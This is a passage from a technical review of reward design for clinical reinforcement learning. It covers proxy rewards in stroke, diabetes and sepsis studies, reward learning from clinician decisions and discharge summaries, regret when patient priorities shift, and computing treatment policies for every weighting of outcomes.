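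The fall matters because it suggests an error in the estimates. If the prediction uses only what doctors knew at the start, subtracting it changes every policy's average reward by the same amount, because every policy faces the same patients. The true gap between the learned policy and the doctors therefore stays the same, so if the estimated gap changes, at least one of the estimates is wrong. The argument isn't conclusive here, because the corrected reward also drops the separate terms for death and good recovery, and each reward produced a new policy. But those differences would need to have a large effect to explain a gain that vanishes twice.

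The problem therefore lies mainly in the estimate rather than the goal. Patients do want a low Rankin score, and with perfect data an algorithm would learn the same policy with or without subtracting the prognosis. The goal had a separate problem that subtracting the prognosis could not fix. Disability after three months was a poor measure of whether these drugs had worked, because they mainly prevent another stroke and do little to speed recovery from the first.

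Other parts of the study are less convincing. The estimate of −0.0065 is significantly below zero, but a procedure that only removed bias should have landed near the truth instead of overshooting it. Rhee reports that correcting the final reward accounts for 218.6% of the total change, but that figure mostly reflects the overshoot. The appendix describes the prediction model's 743 inputs as available at admission, yet it mentions removing discharge scores and length of stay from the same pool only for the policy's inputs, so the prediction model may have used them. If it did, the correction subtracted some of the treatment's effect along with the prognosis. Rhee calculates that the correction could hide at most 27% of a real benefit, which would raise +0.0033 only to +0.0045, but this assumes that the inputs come from before treatment.

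Finally, 98.3% of the patient features did not change between the two decisions, so the data had little sequential structure for reinforcement learning to exploit. The study is good evidence that a positive result can depend on the reward, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens elsewhere.

### Glucose control with the wrong goal

Researchers can measure the harm a wrong reward does in a simulator, where they choose both the true reward and the wrong one. They can't do this with hospital data because nobody knows the true reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which a program decides every five minutes how much insulin to give, based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses.

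Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on a proxy reward, a measure of glycaemic risk, which reflects the chance of an acute episode of low blood sugar. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, made up of hospital visits and insulin. The larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. The study priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units.

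Whether this counts as harm depends on the patient. Someone with good insurance would probably welcome the larger network, since it made dangerous lows less likely. Pan and colleagues had in mind a poorer patient who would choose the cheapest plan over the safest. So the experiment can also be read as a case where two patients weigh safety and money differently, and the designer used the wrong patient's weights.

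The study covered nine proxies in four simulators, most of them unrelated to medicine. Pan and colleagues sorted the proxies by whether they gave the right outcomes the wrong weights, measured a different outcome from the one intended, or covered too small a part of the problem. Five of the nine led to worse true results. In four of those, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size, while in the glucose simulator it declined more smoothly. The proxy and the true reward usually remained positively correlated even then, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have had no warning.

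Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later used the same kind of glucose simulator with the roles reversed. The true reward was the patient's health, and the proxy prioritised lower spending on insulin. Their existing "base" policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands; closer to zero is better). A policy trained on the true reward reached −43.4, while one that optimised the proxy without restraint fell to −599.0, about eight times as bad as the base policy.

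The proxy had looked reasonable beforehand. Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a *correlated proxy* if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy did. The correlation holds for ordinary care, but a strong optimiser searches for whatever raises the proxy, including situations that ordinary care almost never produces. In those situations, the two rewards may not be correlated.

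Their remedy is to penalise a policy for moving into such situations. The program maximises

proxy reward − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards and σ is the spread of the proxy under the base policy. χ² grows when the new policy often reaches combinations of patient state and treatment that the base policy rarely reached. The factor √(1 − r²) is 0.6 when r = 0.8 and 0.2 when r = 0.98, so the new policy needs less restraint when the proxy is better. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement, so a gain is guaranteed only when that bound is above zero.

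In the glucose simulator, this penalty brought the true reward to −47.6, closing about 86% of the gap between the base policy and the one trained on the true reward. A more common penalty, which only keeps the doses similar, gave −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy. It did worse because it still allows slightly less insulin at each step, which over many steps can push glucose far outside the healthy range. A hospital could miss this if it reviewed a policy by comparing its individual doses with those of clinicians.

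The remedy is harder to use on a ward than in a simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best penalty strength they tried, which can't be identified without the true reward. The formula for λ has the same problem, because r depends on the true reward. Their policies could also be trained by trial and error in the simulator, while a policy for patients has to be learned from records. Finally, a policy that stays close to current care can preserve the mistakes in that care.

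### Learning the reward from clinicians' decisions

Because hand-written rewards go wrong so easily, an alternative is to learn the reward from data. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from what clinicians did and searches for a reward under which their decisions would have been best. The simplest version picks outcome weights, works out the best policy for them, and compares that policy with the clinicians' behaviour. It then adjusts the weights and repeats the process until the two resemble each other. Tan and colleagues cite earlier applications to sepsis, mechanical ventilation and sedation.

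The invented hypotension example shows how little this can reveal. Fluids early scored 10 for blood flow and 2 for freedom from overload, while a vasopressor early scored 4 and 9. If w is the weight on blood flow and 1 − w is the weight on freedom from overload, the totals are 2 + 8w and 9 − 5w, which are equal at w = 0.54. A clinician who always starts a vasopressor early could therefore be placing any weight below 0.54 on blood flow. A clinician who prefers "a little of both" is even harder to interpret, because that policy never has the highest total under any weights, and the method would have to treat a sensible compromise as a mistake.

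Classical inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that clinicians act nearly optimally. Tan and colleagues object that this assumption often fails because expertise, local protocols and patients all vary. If a ward uses more fluids because it is short of infusion pumps, the reward learned from its doctors' decisions would not penalize fluid overload, even if the doctors wanted to avoid it. The same would happen with decisions made some years ago by doctors who wanted to avoid overload but didn't know that large volumes could cause it.

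### Learning from comparisons between patient courses

Another approach asks people to compare results. Someone looks at two patients' courses and says which went better, and a model learns a reward that gives the better course a higher total. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two totals into a probability:

P(course i is better than course j) = exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

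Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. A judge can recognise a good recovery without knowing which treatment was right, so this method doesn't assume that experts' decisions are optimal. But it requires many comparisons, and clinicians' time is expensive.

Tan and colleagues replaced most of that work with a language model that reads discharge summaries, in which doctors describe the patient's stay and condition on leaving. The main data covered 25,370 intensive-care stays with sepsis at a hospital in Boston between 2008 and 2019. The method has five steps:

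1. The language model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads the narrative parts of a summary along with a few facts such as length of stay. It scores the whole course from 1, for a rapid and possibly avoidable death, to 5, for a good recovery.
2. It also rates, from 0 to 1, how informative the summary is about sepsis treatment.
3. The program forms pairs of patients with different scores. Each pair counts in proportion to the score gap times the two relevance ratings. Scores of 5 and 2 with ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 give 3 × 0.72 = 2.16, while scores of 5 and 4 with the same ratings give 0.72.
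4. A small neural network learns a reward for each combination of patient state and treatment, so that better courses have higher totals. Pairs with larger score gaps must end up further apart.
5. An offline algorithm learns a treatment policy from this reward.

Only the last two steps use the data on vital signs and drugs, which Tan and colleagues summarised in four-hour blocks. The trained system no longer needs the summaries, so it could in principle run on routine measurements alone.

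The language model applied the scale much as doctors did. Three clinicians on the research team scored 150 summaries, and the model's agreement with them was 0.910, where 1 is perfect, against 0.917 among the clinicians. The learned reward also correlated more strongly with recovery than the three earlier, hand-written rewards did. Its correlation was 0.48 with days free of organ support and 0.59 with condition at discharge, while theirs were at most 0.38 and 0.41. It correlated slightly less strongly with death than the death-only reward did, at −0.57 against −0.64. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients and trained again, all the correlations fell to 0.12 or less, so the summaries did contribute to the result.

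It is much less clear whether the resulting policy would help patients. Tan and colleagues measured how far each patient's actual treatment was from the policy's recommendations and related that distance to the outcome, adjusting for age, initial severity and other factors. Each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week, a stronger association than for the other rewards. It was also associated with about 60% higher odds of death, similar to the result for the policies that used death or SOFA. The reward and the method held up in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, where the effects were smaller but the ranking was the same.

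The study acknowledges that these are associations, and some of them probably result from the policy's preference for lower doses. The policy recommends little treatment for milder cases and moderate treatment for severe ones, so distance from it increases with dose almost by definition. Patients who received heavy treatment are also likely to have been deteriorating in ways that initial severity doesn't capture. A random policy showed only weak links with outcomes, but this does not rule out the explanation, because a random policy has no preference for low doses.

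The problem Rhee describes could also affect the learned reward. Discharge summaries reflect how ill patients were on arrival as well as how well doctors treated them, and Tan and colleagues did not subtract the expected course before training. In patients with low SOFA scores, the learned reward consistently penalised higher doses of fluids and vasopressors. Those doses may have done harm, but doctors may also have given them to patients who were getting worse, in which case the reward penalises the response to the deterioration. A natural next test would be to compare each summary's score with a score predicted from the patient's condition on arrival.

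### What a learned reward inherits

The learned reward in the sepsis study still depends on the designer's judgement, through the instructions given to the language model. These instructions assign a plan for hospice or comfort care a score of 3, meaning survival with a poor outcome. For a patient with advanced cancer who wanted to stop intensive treatment and did so, being discharged to such care might have been the best available result. The high agreement with clinicians doesn't rule out this problem, because the clinicians used the same scale. The summary also may not include the patient's view, because a doctor writes it, usually for other doctors.

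The reward also reflects what doctors considered a good course when the data were recorded, and the records end in 2019 for Boston and 2016 for Amsterdam. Rhee's registry gives some idea of how quickly practice can change. A policy trained on patients from before the 2018 guidelines chose the same treatment as doctors in only 65.4% of later cases. Rhee takes this as evidence that practice changed, but such a policy is not meant to copy doctors and would sometimes disagree with them in any year.

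If priorities change, a learned reward is harder to correct than a hand-written one. A hospital that cares more about organ failure can raise a coefficient in the SOFA formula. The network trained on discharge summaries returns a single number, with no separate weight for each outcome that can be adjusted. To give more weight to avoiding dialysis, someone would have to rewrite the scale, score the summaries again, and retrain both the reward and the policy. A hospital could check whether this is necessary by asking current patients and clinicians to compare some recent treatment courses and counting how often the old reward agrees with them.

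Learning a reward from comparisons still seems more promising than inverse reinforcement learning, because a judge can report that a course of treatment went badly even when every doctor at the time would have chosen the same treatment. Inverse reinforcement learning lacks this outside check on doctors' choices. But no patients made comparisons in the sepsis study, and they should make at least some if the aim is to learn what patients want.

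### Should reward design count as research?

*Reward the Reward Designer*, a 2025 position paper by Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, argues that reward design is the bottleneck for clinical reinforcement learning. Games come with a score, while in healthcare someone has to craft, validate and interpret the reward. The paper proposes guidelines based on case studies and calls for a culture in which researchers benchmark and publish reward designs and receive credit for them as contributions in their own right.

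The sepsis and stroke studies support the diagnosis. Rhee changed only the reward, and a significant gain disappeared. That is a larger effect than most new algorithms have in either direction. Rhee also checked three highly cited clinical papers and found that none reported a test for prognosis hidden in the reward. If journals treated the reward as a result that needs its own evidence, such tests might become routine.

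Benchmarks are the harder part of the proposal. In a simulator, a benchmark can score a proxy against the true reward, as Pan and colleagues did. Hospital records contain no true reward, and Tan and colleagues point out that ranking policies by estimated value makes little sense when each policy has a different reward, so they compared the policies on outcomes such as death, organ support and condition at discharge. But when one reward does better on survival and another on recovery, a benchmark can rank the two only after someone has decided how much each outcome counts, which is the judgment the reward was supposed to encode. A leaderboard could then lead a whole field to adopt one group's weights.

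Publication avoids this drawback. A paper could give the full formula, the source of each coefficient, the outcomes the designers left out, and the people they consulted. A hospital considering the system years later could then check whether its own patients want the same things.

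## How does a policy tuned to one trade-off fail under another?

A policy tuned to a published reward may still work well in a hospital whose patients want something different from what the reward encodes, or it may give most of them a treatment they would refuse. The result depends on how far the patients' weights on each outcome differ from those in the reward, and on what the other available treatments offer.

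### Three regimens

In this invented example, three drug regimens for a chronic illness each have scores from 0 to 1 for efficacy and tolerability. Efficacy has weight w, and tolerability has weight 1 − w.

| Regimen | Efficacy | Tolerability | Total at w = 0.75 | Total at w = 0.6 | Total at w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (aggressive) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| B (moderate) | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6875 | 0.68 | 0.6625 |
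| C (gentle) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.775 |

The totals are 0.3 + 0.6w for regimen A, 0.65 + 0.05w for B and 0.9 − 0.5w for C. Setting them equal in pairs gives the values of w where the best regimen changes. A is best when w is above 0.636, B is best between 0.455 and 0.636, and C is best below 0.455.

Suppose a clinic chose A when w was 0.75. If w falls to 0.65, A is still the best regimen. At w = 0.6, B would be better, but A's regret is only 0.02, which is as bad as losing about 0.03 in efficacy. At w = 0.25, C would be better and A's regret is 0.325, which a patient with those weights would find as bad as losing 0.43 in tolerability, on a scale that runs to 1.

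The total for a fixed regimen is a straight line in w, because only the weights on its scores change. The best achievable total at each w is the highest of the three lines. As w rises, it follows C, then B, then A, with slopes of −0.5, 0.05 and 0.6. This curve is convex and piecewise linear, meaning that it is made of straight pieces whose slopes increase with w. The best total for policies with many steps has the same shape if the reward is a weighted sum and there are finitely many states and treatments, although it may have far more pieces.

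Because of this shape, the harm from an outdated policy grows faster the further the weights move from those it was tuned to. Between w = 0.636 and w = 0.455, each fall of 0.01 in w adds 0.0055 to A's regret. Below 0.455, where C becomes the best alternative, each such fall adds 0.011. A clinic that saw almost no harm from a small shift in priorities could badly underestimate the harm from a shift three times as large.

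### An upper limit on the loss

A short proof bounds the regret for any number of outcomes. Let w0 be the list of learning-phase weights and w the list of deployment weights. V_old lists the outcome values of the best policy at w0, and V_new lists those of the best policy at w. A dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

regret = w · (V_new − V_old) = (w − w0) · (V_new − V_old) + w0 · (V_new − V_old)

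The last term cannot be positive, because the old policy was best at w0, so regret ≤ (w − w0) · (V_new − V_old).

When the weights move from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.6, 0.4), B replaces A as the best regimen. The weights change by −0.15 and +0.15, and switching from A to B changes the outcomes by −0.2 and +0.35. Multiplying each weight change by the matching outcome change and adding the results gives an upper limit on regret of 0.03 + 0.0525 = 0.0825. The true regret is 0.02. The difference, 0.0625, is how much worse B would have been than A at the old weights. For the larger shift to w = 0.25, the limit is 0.55 and the true regret is 0.325.

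The loss is negligible if the weights have barely changed or if the old and new policies lead to nearly the same outcomes, and it is zero if the old policy is still the best one. This may be why the choice of reward mattered so little in Zhang and colleagues' work on hypotension, since their method kept every policy close to past practice. But the loss is then measured only against the best policy within that restricted set, and a patient with unusual priorities might want a policy outside it.

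The proof assumes that the old policy was the best for the old weights. If a learned policy fell short of the best by ε, the limit rises by ε. The limit also covers only the outcomes included in the reward, so it does not bound the harm from an omitted one, such as fluid overload. V_new also has to be estimated, which is difficult when few past patients received the treatments that the new weights favour.

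### The average patient or the worst-off patient?

*A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) defines the optimal regime as the one with the greatest average benefit if the whole population followed it, which is the usual aim in this field. When patients weigh outcomes differently, a fixed regimen's average total equals its total at the average weight, because the total is linear in the weight w.

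Suppose that 80% of the clinic's patients have w = 0.75 and 20% have w = 0.25. At the average weight of 0.65, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.6825, so A is the better choice. But for each patient in the minority, A scores 0.325 below their best treatment, while B scores only 0.1125 below it. Menges and colleagues found a similar split among the men they surveyed, so a minority of this size is realistic.

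The alternative is to choose the regimen whose largest regret is smallest. Over the range from w = 0.25 to w = 0.75, the largest regret is 0.325 for A, 0.225 for C and 0.1125 for B, so B is the choice, even though it is not the best regimen at either end of the range. Only the two ends need checking, because each regimen's regret is a convex curve minus a straight line, which is still convex and so is largest at one end.

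This approach makes sense when a hospital doesn't know how its patients' weights are distributed, or when a severe loss for a few people matters more than a small loss for many. However, the result depends heavily on the range of weights considered. If nobody's weight on efficacy is below about 0.52, A has the smallest worst-case regret, so a dispute about one extreme patient could decide everyone's treatment. Both approaches also assume that a loss of 0.1 is equally bad for two people with different weights. Making each person's weights sum to one puts the losses on a common scale, but it doesn't show that equal losses are equally bad for different people.

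The clinic should ask patients about their preferences when it can. If half of them have w = 0.25 and half have w = 0.75, giving everyone B yields an average total of 0.675, while giving each patient the regimen that suits them yields 0.7625. That gain of 0.0875 is larger than the 0.025 difference between giving everyone B and giving everyone C. A worst-case policy is therefore more useful as a default for patients who can't answer than as a substitute for asking.

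### What a sequence of treatments adds

The table compares regimens from the start of treatment, but a patient who has already had an aggressive course can no longer start with C. Suppose that the first course of A damages her nerves, and that switching to gentler drugs then gives an efficacy of 0.6 and a tolerability of 0.5. At w = 0.25, the total is 0.525 if she switches and 0.45 if she stays on A. The gain of 0.075 is less than a quarter of the 0.325 she would have gained by starting with C.

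Overriding single recommendations may not help much either. The old weights affect a first treatment's Q-value through both the later rewards and the choice of later treatments. An aggressive first drug may have scored well only because the calculation assumed an aggressive second drug would follow. If the doctor rejects the second drug, the patient has suffered the side effects of the first without the benefit that was supposed to justify them.

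*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence. The same principle seems sensible for weights. A hospital could check a patient's priorities more carefully before a treatment that removes later options than before one the doctor can stop the next day.

A sequence of decisions also makes the new policy harder to evaluate. If doctors chose the gentle option a fifth of the time at each of four decisions, independently, only 16 patients in 10,000 would have received it all four times. A hospital whose priorities have moved towards gentle care would have to use data from those 16 patients to estimate the new policy's benefit. It might have data from thousands of patients for the old policy, which resembles past practice.

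The estimates may also be biased in favour of gentler care, as Gottesman and colleagues found with sepsis records. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar bias and presents a method that reduces it. The method also flags treatments that are rare in the records and offers several viable options instead of one. Without such a correction, a hospital that put more weight on avoiding side effects would probably underestimate how much survival it was giving up.

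### A trade-off that researchers could measure

Most studies can't measure regret directly, because a patient's record shows the result of only one course of treatment. Urinary tract infections are an exception. A laboratory can grow the bacteria from a urine sample and test every common antibiotic on them, so past records show which drugs the bacteria would have resisted, including drugs the patient never took. The results take days, and the doctor has to prescribe something in the meantime.

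Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, used 15,806 samples from 13,682 women at two Boston hospitals. The policy chose among four antibiotics. Nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are first-line drugs, while ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin are second-line drugs that fail less often. Heavy use of second-line drugs makes resistance more common in the whole population, so much of the cost falls on future patients. The reward for each prescription was

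w × (1 if the drug works) + (1 − w) × (1 if the drug is first-line)

One of Boominathan and colleagues' three methods predicts each drug's chance of working from the patient's history and picks the drug with the highest expected reward. Varying w from 0.85 to 1 produces a set of policies with different trade-offs. They trained the models on samples from 2007 to 2013 and tested the policies on 3,941 samples from 2014 to 2016. The table shows two of these policies. Its last two rows follow from the resistance rates in the test samples.

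| Prescribing rule | Drug ineffective | Second-line drug used |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Learned policy, more weight on effectiveness | 9.0% | 28.2% |
| Learned policy, more weight on sparing second-line drugs | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 11.0% | 0% |
| Ciprofloxacin for everyone | 6.4% | 100% |

The first learned policy prevents 1.8 more failures per 100 women than the second but leads to 27.2 more second-line prescriptions, or about 15 per additional failure prevented. The two policies yield the same reward when the weight on effectiveness, w, is 0.94. If the true weight is 0.85, the first policy yields 0.026 less reward per patient than the second. If only effectiveness counts (w = 1), it yields 0.018 more.

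Larger mistakes are possible when a policy considers only effectiveness. An earlier method of this kind, which Boominathan and colleagues used for comparison, prescribed almost nothing but second-line drugs, and they say it would not be useful in practice. Giving everyone ciprofloxacin closely approximates that method. At w = 0.9, the ciprofloxacin rule scores 0.842, below the doctors' 0.859 and well below the 0.902 of the policy that spares second-line drugs. A rule that is nearly ideal at w = 1 is therefore worse than ordinary practice after a shift of only 0.1. The score falls so far behind because the rule uses second-line drugs 99 percentage points more often than the sparing policy.

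Both learned policies do better than the doctors on both outcomes, so they come out ahead whatever the weight. Giving every woman nitrofurantoin also beats the doctors on both, and the second learned policy prevents only 0.2 more failures per 100 women than that rule. The first has a clearer advantage. It fails in 9.0% of cases, whereas giving ciprofloxacin to a random 28.2% of women and nitrofurantoin to the rest would fail in about 9.7%. The modest gain fits the quality of the predictions, which scored between 0.56 and 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Doctors may also have had reasons to avoid nitrofurantoin that a resistance test doesn't show, such as an allergy.

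The doctors' trade-off seems to have changed during the study. Between the training and test periods, nitrofurantoin rose from 15.9% to 34.5% of prescriptions, and second-line drugs fell from 42.5% to 33.5%. Resistance to ciprofloxacin also rose slightly, from 5.3% to 6.4%, so doctors may have been responding to resistance as well as to new priorities. In either case, a system trained to copy the earlier doctors would have prescribed second-line drugs more often than the later doctors did.

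Boominathan and colleagues also tested a policy that could leave some cases to the doctor, which might limit the damage from a wrong weight. With w = 0.92, the policy reduced ineffective prescriptions among the cases it handled by 2.0 points when it left 45% of cases to doctors and by 3.1 points when it left 85%. Across all patients, however, leaving more cases to doctors lowered the reduction from about 1.1 points to 0.5. The reward for leaving a case to the doctor also depends on w, so under a wrong weight the policy will hand over the wrong cases.

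This is the cleanest measurement of a treatment trade-off described here, but it involves a single decision and measures resistance in the laboratory, not the woman's recovery. Boominathan and colleagues call it a special case, much simpler than learning from records that lack the outcomes of treatments the patient did not receive.

### When random treatment wins

Sepsis is a harder case because treatment involves many decisions and only one course is observed per patient. *Position*, the re-evaluation by Luo, Pan and colleagues, compared ten policies for choosing one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. Four came from reinforcement learning, and one imitated clinicians. The other five ignored the patient's state and are a useful check, because a sound evaluation should not rank them above good care.

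The table gives estimates from weighted importance sampling for seven of the policies, with the clinicians' actual average for comparison. Each column uses one of the three sepsis rewards described earlier, and higher values are better. DQN is a standard Q-learning algorithm.

| Policy | Survival only | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' actual average | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 |
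| Never treat | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Always give the maximum doses | −89.05 | −12.25 | −4.62 |
| Pick any dose at random | 86.80 | 16.26 | −3.84 |
| Pick at random, as often as clinicians used each dose | 86.87 | 16.43 | −3.78 |
| Imitate clinicians | 86.66 | 15.49 | −4.22 |
| DQN | 87.62 | 12.41 | −3.79 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 89.37 | 13.84 | −4.10 |

Conservative Q-learning ranks first under the survival reward. Drawing doses at random, with the same frequencies as the clinicians, ranks first under the other two. Both random rules beat the clinicians under every reward, and never treating anyone does so under two of the three. These results don't show that doctors could treat sepsis with random doses, and *Position* is surely right to take them as a sign that the evaluation is unreliable.

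The scores for never treating and for the winning random rule probably each rest on a single patient, or on a few survivors with records of the same length. The survival reward is 100 at the last step, and each step of delay multiplies it by 0.99. A survivor with 18 four-hour steps earns 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.29, which is exactly the score for never treating. A survivor with 15 steps earns 86.87, exactly the score of the winning random rule. The clinicians' average includes everyone who died, so it could hardly be as high. When *Position* repeatedly resampled the patients, the random rule's score fell from 86.87 to 54.6, as one would expect if it depended on very few people.

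Changing the evaluation method altered the ranking more than changing the reward did. The study also used a doubly robust estimator, which combines importance weights with a fitted model of value and should be accurate if either part is correct. Under importance sampling, always giving the maximum doses ranked last for the survival reward and for SOFA and lactate. Under the doubly robust estimator, it ranked second of ten for all three rewards. That estimator also valued the imitation policy at −0.54 under the survival reward, although the clinicians it imitated averaged 61.54. *Position* attributes this to errors in both parts of the estimator.

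By contrast, the five rules that ignore the patient kept the same order under all three rewards with either of these two estimators. These rules don't change with the reward, so they isolate its effect, which was too small to reorder them. The algorithms learned a new policy for each reward, so their changes in rank mix the effects of new goals, new training and noisy evaluation. The comparison doesn't show how a policy trained on one reward performs under another, which a hospital with new priorities would need to know.

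A policy could also have a high estimated value while differing from medical practice. Under NEWS2, DQN had nearly the best score, but its agreement with clinicians' choices was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the imitation policy. In one subgroup, patients whose risk was falling quickly but unevenly, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90, better than imitation (−3.01) and the clinicians (−3.41). It also agreed with clinicians' choices slightly more often than the imitation policy did. With 12 subgroups and several estimators, though, some results like this would occur by chance.

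Later work supports the warning about evaluation, but not the stronger conclusion that reinforcement learning is no better than chance. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025), a doctoral thesis, repeats the sepsis results and adds tests in simulators, where the true result of each policy is known. In a sepsis simulator, the best learned policy scored 0.17, while the best rule that ignored the patient scored −0.81. With noisy and missing measurements, the scores were −0.05 and −0.82. Random treatment therefore looked competitive in the hospital records but not in the simulator. The thesis shares an author with the original study, so it is not independent confirmation, and a simulator is easier to learn from than hospital records.

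In Luo's diabetes simulator, the advantage of learning also depended on how patients responded to insulin. With standard responses, the best learning algorithm scored 170.6 and the best simple rule scored −187.9. When responses varied, the scores were −144.6 and −182.9, a small gap given how widely results differed between runs. Rhee's stroke study provides more independent support for the concern about rewards. *EpiCare*, a simulated benchmark for long-term care, tests five offline learning algorithms and five evaluation methods. Researchers could also use it to measure regret when the reward weights change after training.

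## Can the best treatment be computed for every set of weights?

The clinic that chose among three regimens needed only a little algebra to find the weights at which each stopped being the best. The problem is harder when a doctor chooses a first drug, sees how the patient responds and then chooses a second, because the weights affect both choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, by Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010), shows how to solve the whole sequence for every weighting of two outcomes in a single calculation. Their longer paper, *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), extends the method to three outcomes and applies it to a large schizophrenia trial.

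The usual approach is to ask a patient for her weights, learn a policy for them and recommend one treatment. Lizotte and colleagues object that accurate weights are slow and difficult to obtain, and that a single recommendation doesn't show whether slightly different weights would have changed it. In slides for the 2010 paper, they call a policy "too prescriptive". They propose *inverse preference elicitation*, which reports the range of weights for which each treatment is the best choice. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, it doesn't try to infer anyone's weights from past decisions. If one drug is best for every weight between 0 and 0.8, most patients can choose without putting a number on their preferences.

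### One line for each treatment

The calculation starts with the last decision because there are no later choices to account for. Lizotte and colleagues illustrate the calculation with four treatments and made-up scores on two outcomes, which could be symptom relief and avoiding weight gain. Let w be the weight on avoiding weight gain and 1 − w the weight on symptom relief.

| Drug | Symptom relief | Avoiding weight gain | Total at weight w |
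|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.6w |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.1w |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 + 0.5w |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.1w |

Each total is a Q-value, and its graph against w is a straight line. Drug 1 has the highest line until w reaches 0.43, drug 2 has the highest from there to 0.75, and drug 3 has the highest after that. Drug 4's line is always 0.2 below drug 2's, so no weight makes drug 4 the best.

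With many treatments, the algorithm avoids unnecessary comparisons between pairs of lines by plotting each drug as a point, with symptom relief on the horizontal axis and avoiding weight gain on the vertical axis. A string pulled tight around the points from the upper right would touch drugs 1, 2 and 3 but not drug 4, and the drugs it touches are exactly those that are best for some weight. This outer boundary is part of the *convex hull*, which a computer can find about as fast as it can sort a list. The hull also puts the drugs in order, so the program only has to work out where neighbouring lines cross.

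The program then stores the best achievable total as a list of *knots* and the total at each one. Knots are the weights at which the line changes direction. In the example the knots are 0, 0.43, 0.75 and 1, and the totals are 0.80, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.70. The line is straight between neighbouring knots, so these eight numbers give the best total for every weight.

### Working backwards

From the last decision, the algorithm works back to the first:

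1. For each possible state at the last decision, find the best total at every weight and store its knots.
2. For each treatment at the decision before, average the stored curves of the states that could follow, according to how likely each state is.
3. Add the treatment's immediate reward, which is a straight line in w and so adds no knots.
4. Collect the knots of all the treatments. Between neighbouring knots every treatment's curve is straight, so the hull method can find the best treatment within each interval.
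5. Repeat the second to fourth steps until the first decision.

Suppose half of the patients who take a given first drug end up in the state described in the table, and the other half end up in a state with only two options, whose totals are 0.9 − 0.6w and 0.4 + 0.4w. These lines cross at w = 0.5. The average of the two states' curves therefore has inner knots at 0.43, 0.5 and 0.75, where its values are 0.593, 0.575 and 0.638. At each knot, the best second drug changes for some patients.

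Because of these knots, a drug can be the best first treatment over two separate ranges of weights, which cannot happen at the last decision. For example, a first drug that allows either aggressive or gentle treatment later might suit patients with extreme weights in either direction, while another drug suits those in between.

An earlier method by Barrett and Narayanan averaged two states by combining every point from one with every point from the other. With 100 points per state, it produced 10,000 combinations. Merging two lists of 100 knots produces only about 200 knots, and the difference grows with every further decision.

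### When regression bends the curve the wrong way

The averaging step requires the probability of each next state. In a trial, symptom scores take so many values that few patients have the same score, so Lizotte and colleagues estimate Q by linear regression, as in ordinary fitted Q-iteration.

For the last decision, two regressions are enough, one for each outcome. The regression coefficients at any other weight are a mixture of the two sets:

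β(w) = (1 − w) · β(0) + w · β(1)

For the earlier decision, each patient's regression target includes the best total available in the next state, so the target is now a piecewise linear function of the weight, with its own knots. The program collects the knots from all patients and runs the regression once at each. Between neighbouring knots, every target changes linearly with the weight, so the regression coefficients do too. A finite number of regressions therefore gives the same answer as running fitted Q-iteration for each of the infinitely many weights.

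However, regression can break a useful property of the curves, their convexity. With known probabilities, every curve in the calculation is convex, like the clinic's, meaning that it never bends downwards. Convexity is preserved when we take the highest of several convex curves or average them with positive probabilities. A regression prediction is also a weighted sum of the targets, but some of the multipliers can be negative.

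Suppose a regression uses three patients whose symptoms were at the 0th, 50th and 100th percentiles. For a new patient at the 0th percentile, a fitted straight line predicts

5/6 × (first target) + 1/3 × (second target) − 1/6 × (third target)

If the slope of the third patient's curve increases by 0.6 at w = 0.5, where the other two curves are straight, the slope of the prediction falls by 0.1 and the fitted curve bends downwards. The true best total can never bend this way, so the bend is an artefact of the regression.

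Barrett and Narayanan's method can't represent such a curve, because it describes every curve as the highest of a set of straight lines. Neither can several methods for planning when the patient's state is partly hidden, though their mathematics is otherwise similar. Lizotte and colleagues instead store the knots and the curve's values at them, which can describe a curve that bends either way. The search for the best treatment still works, because it only needs the curves to be straight within each interval.

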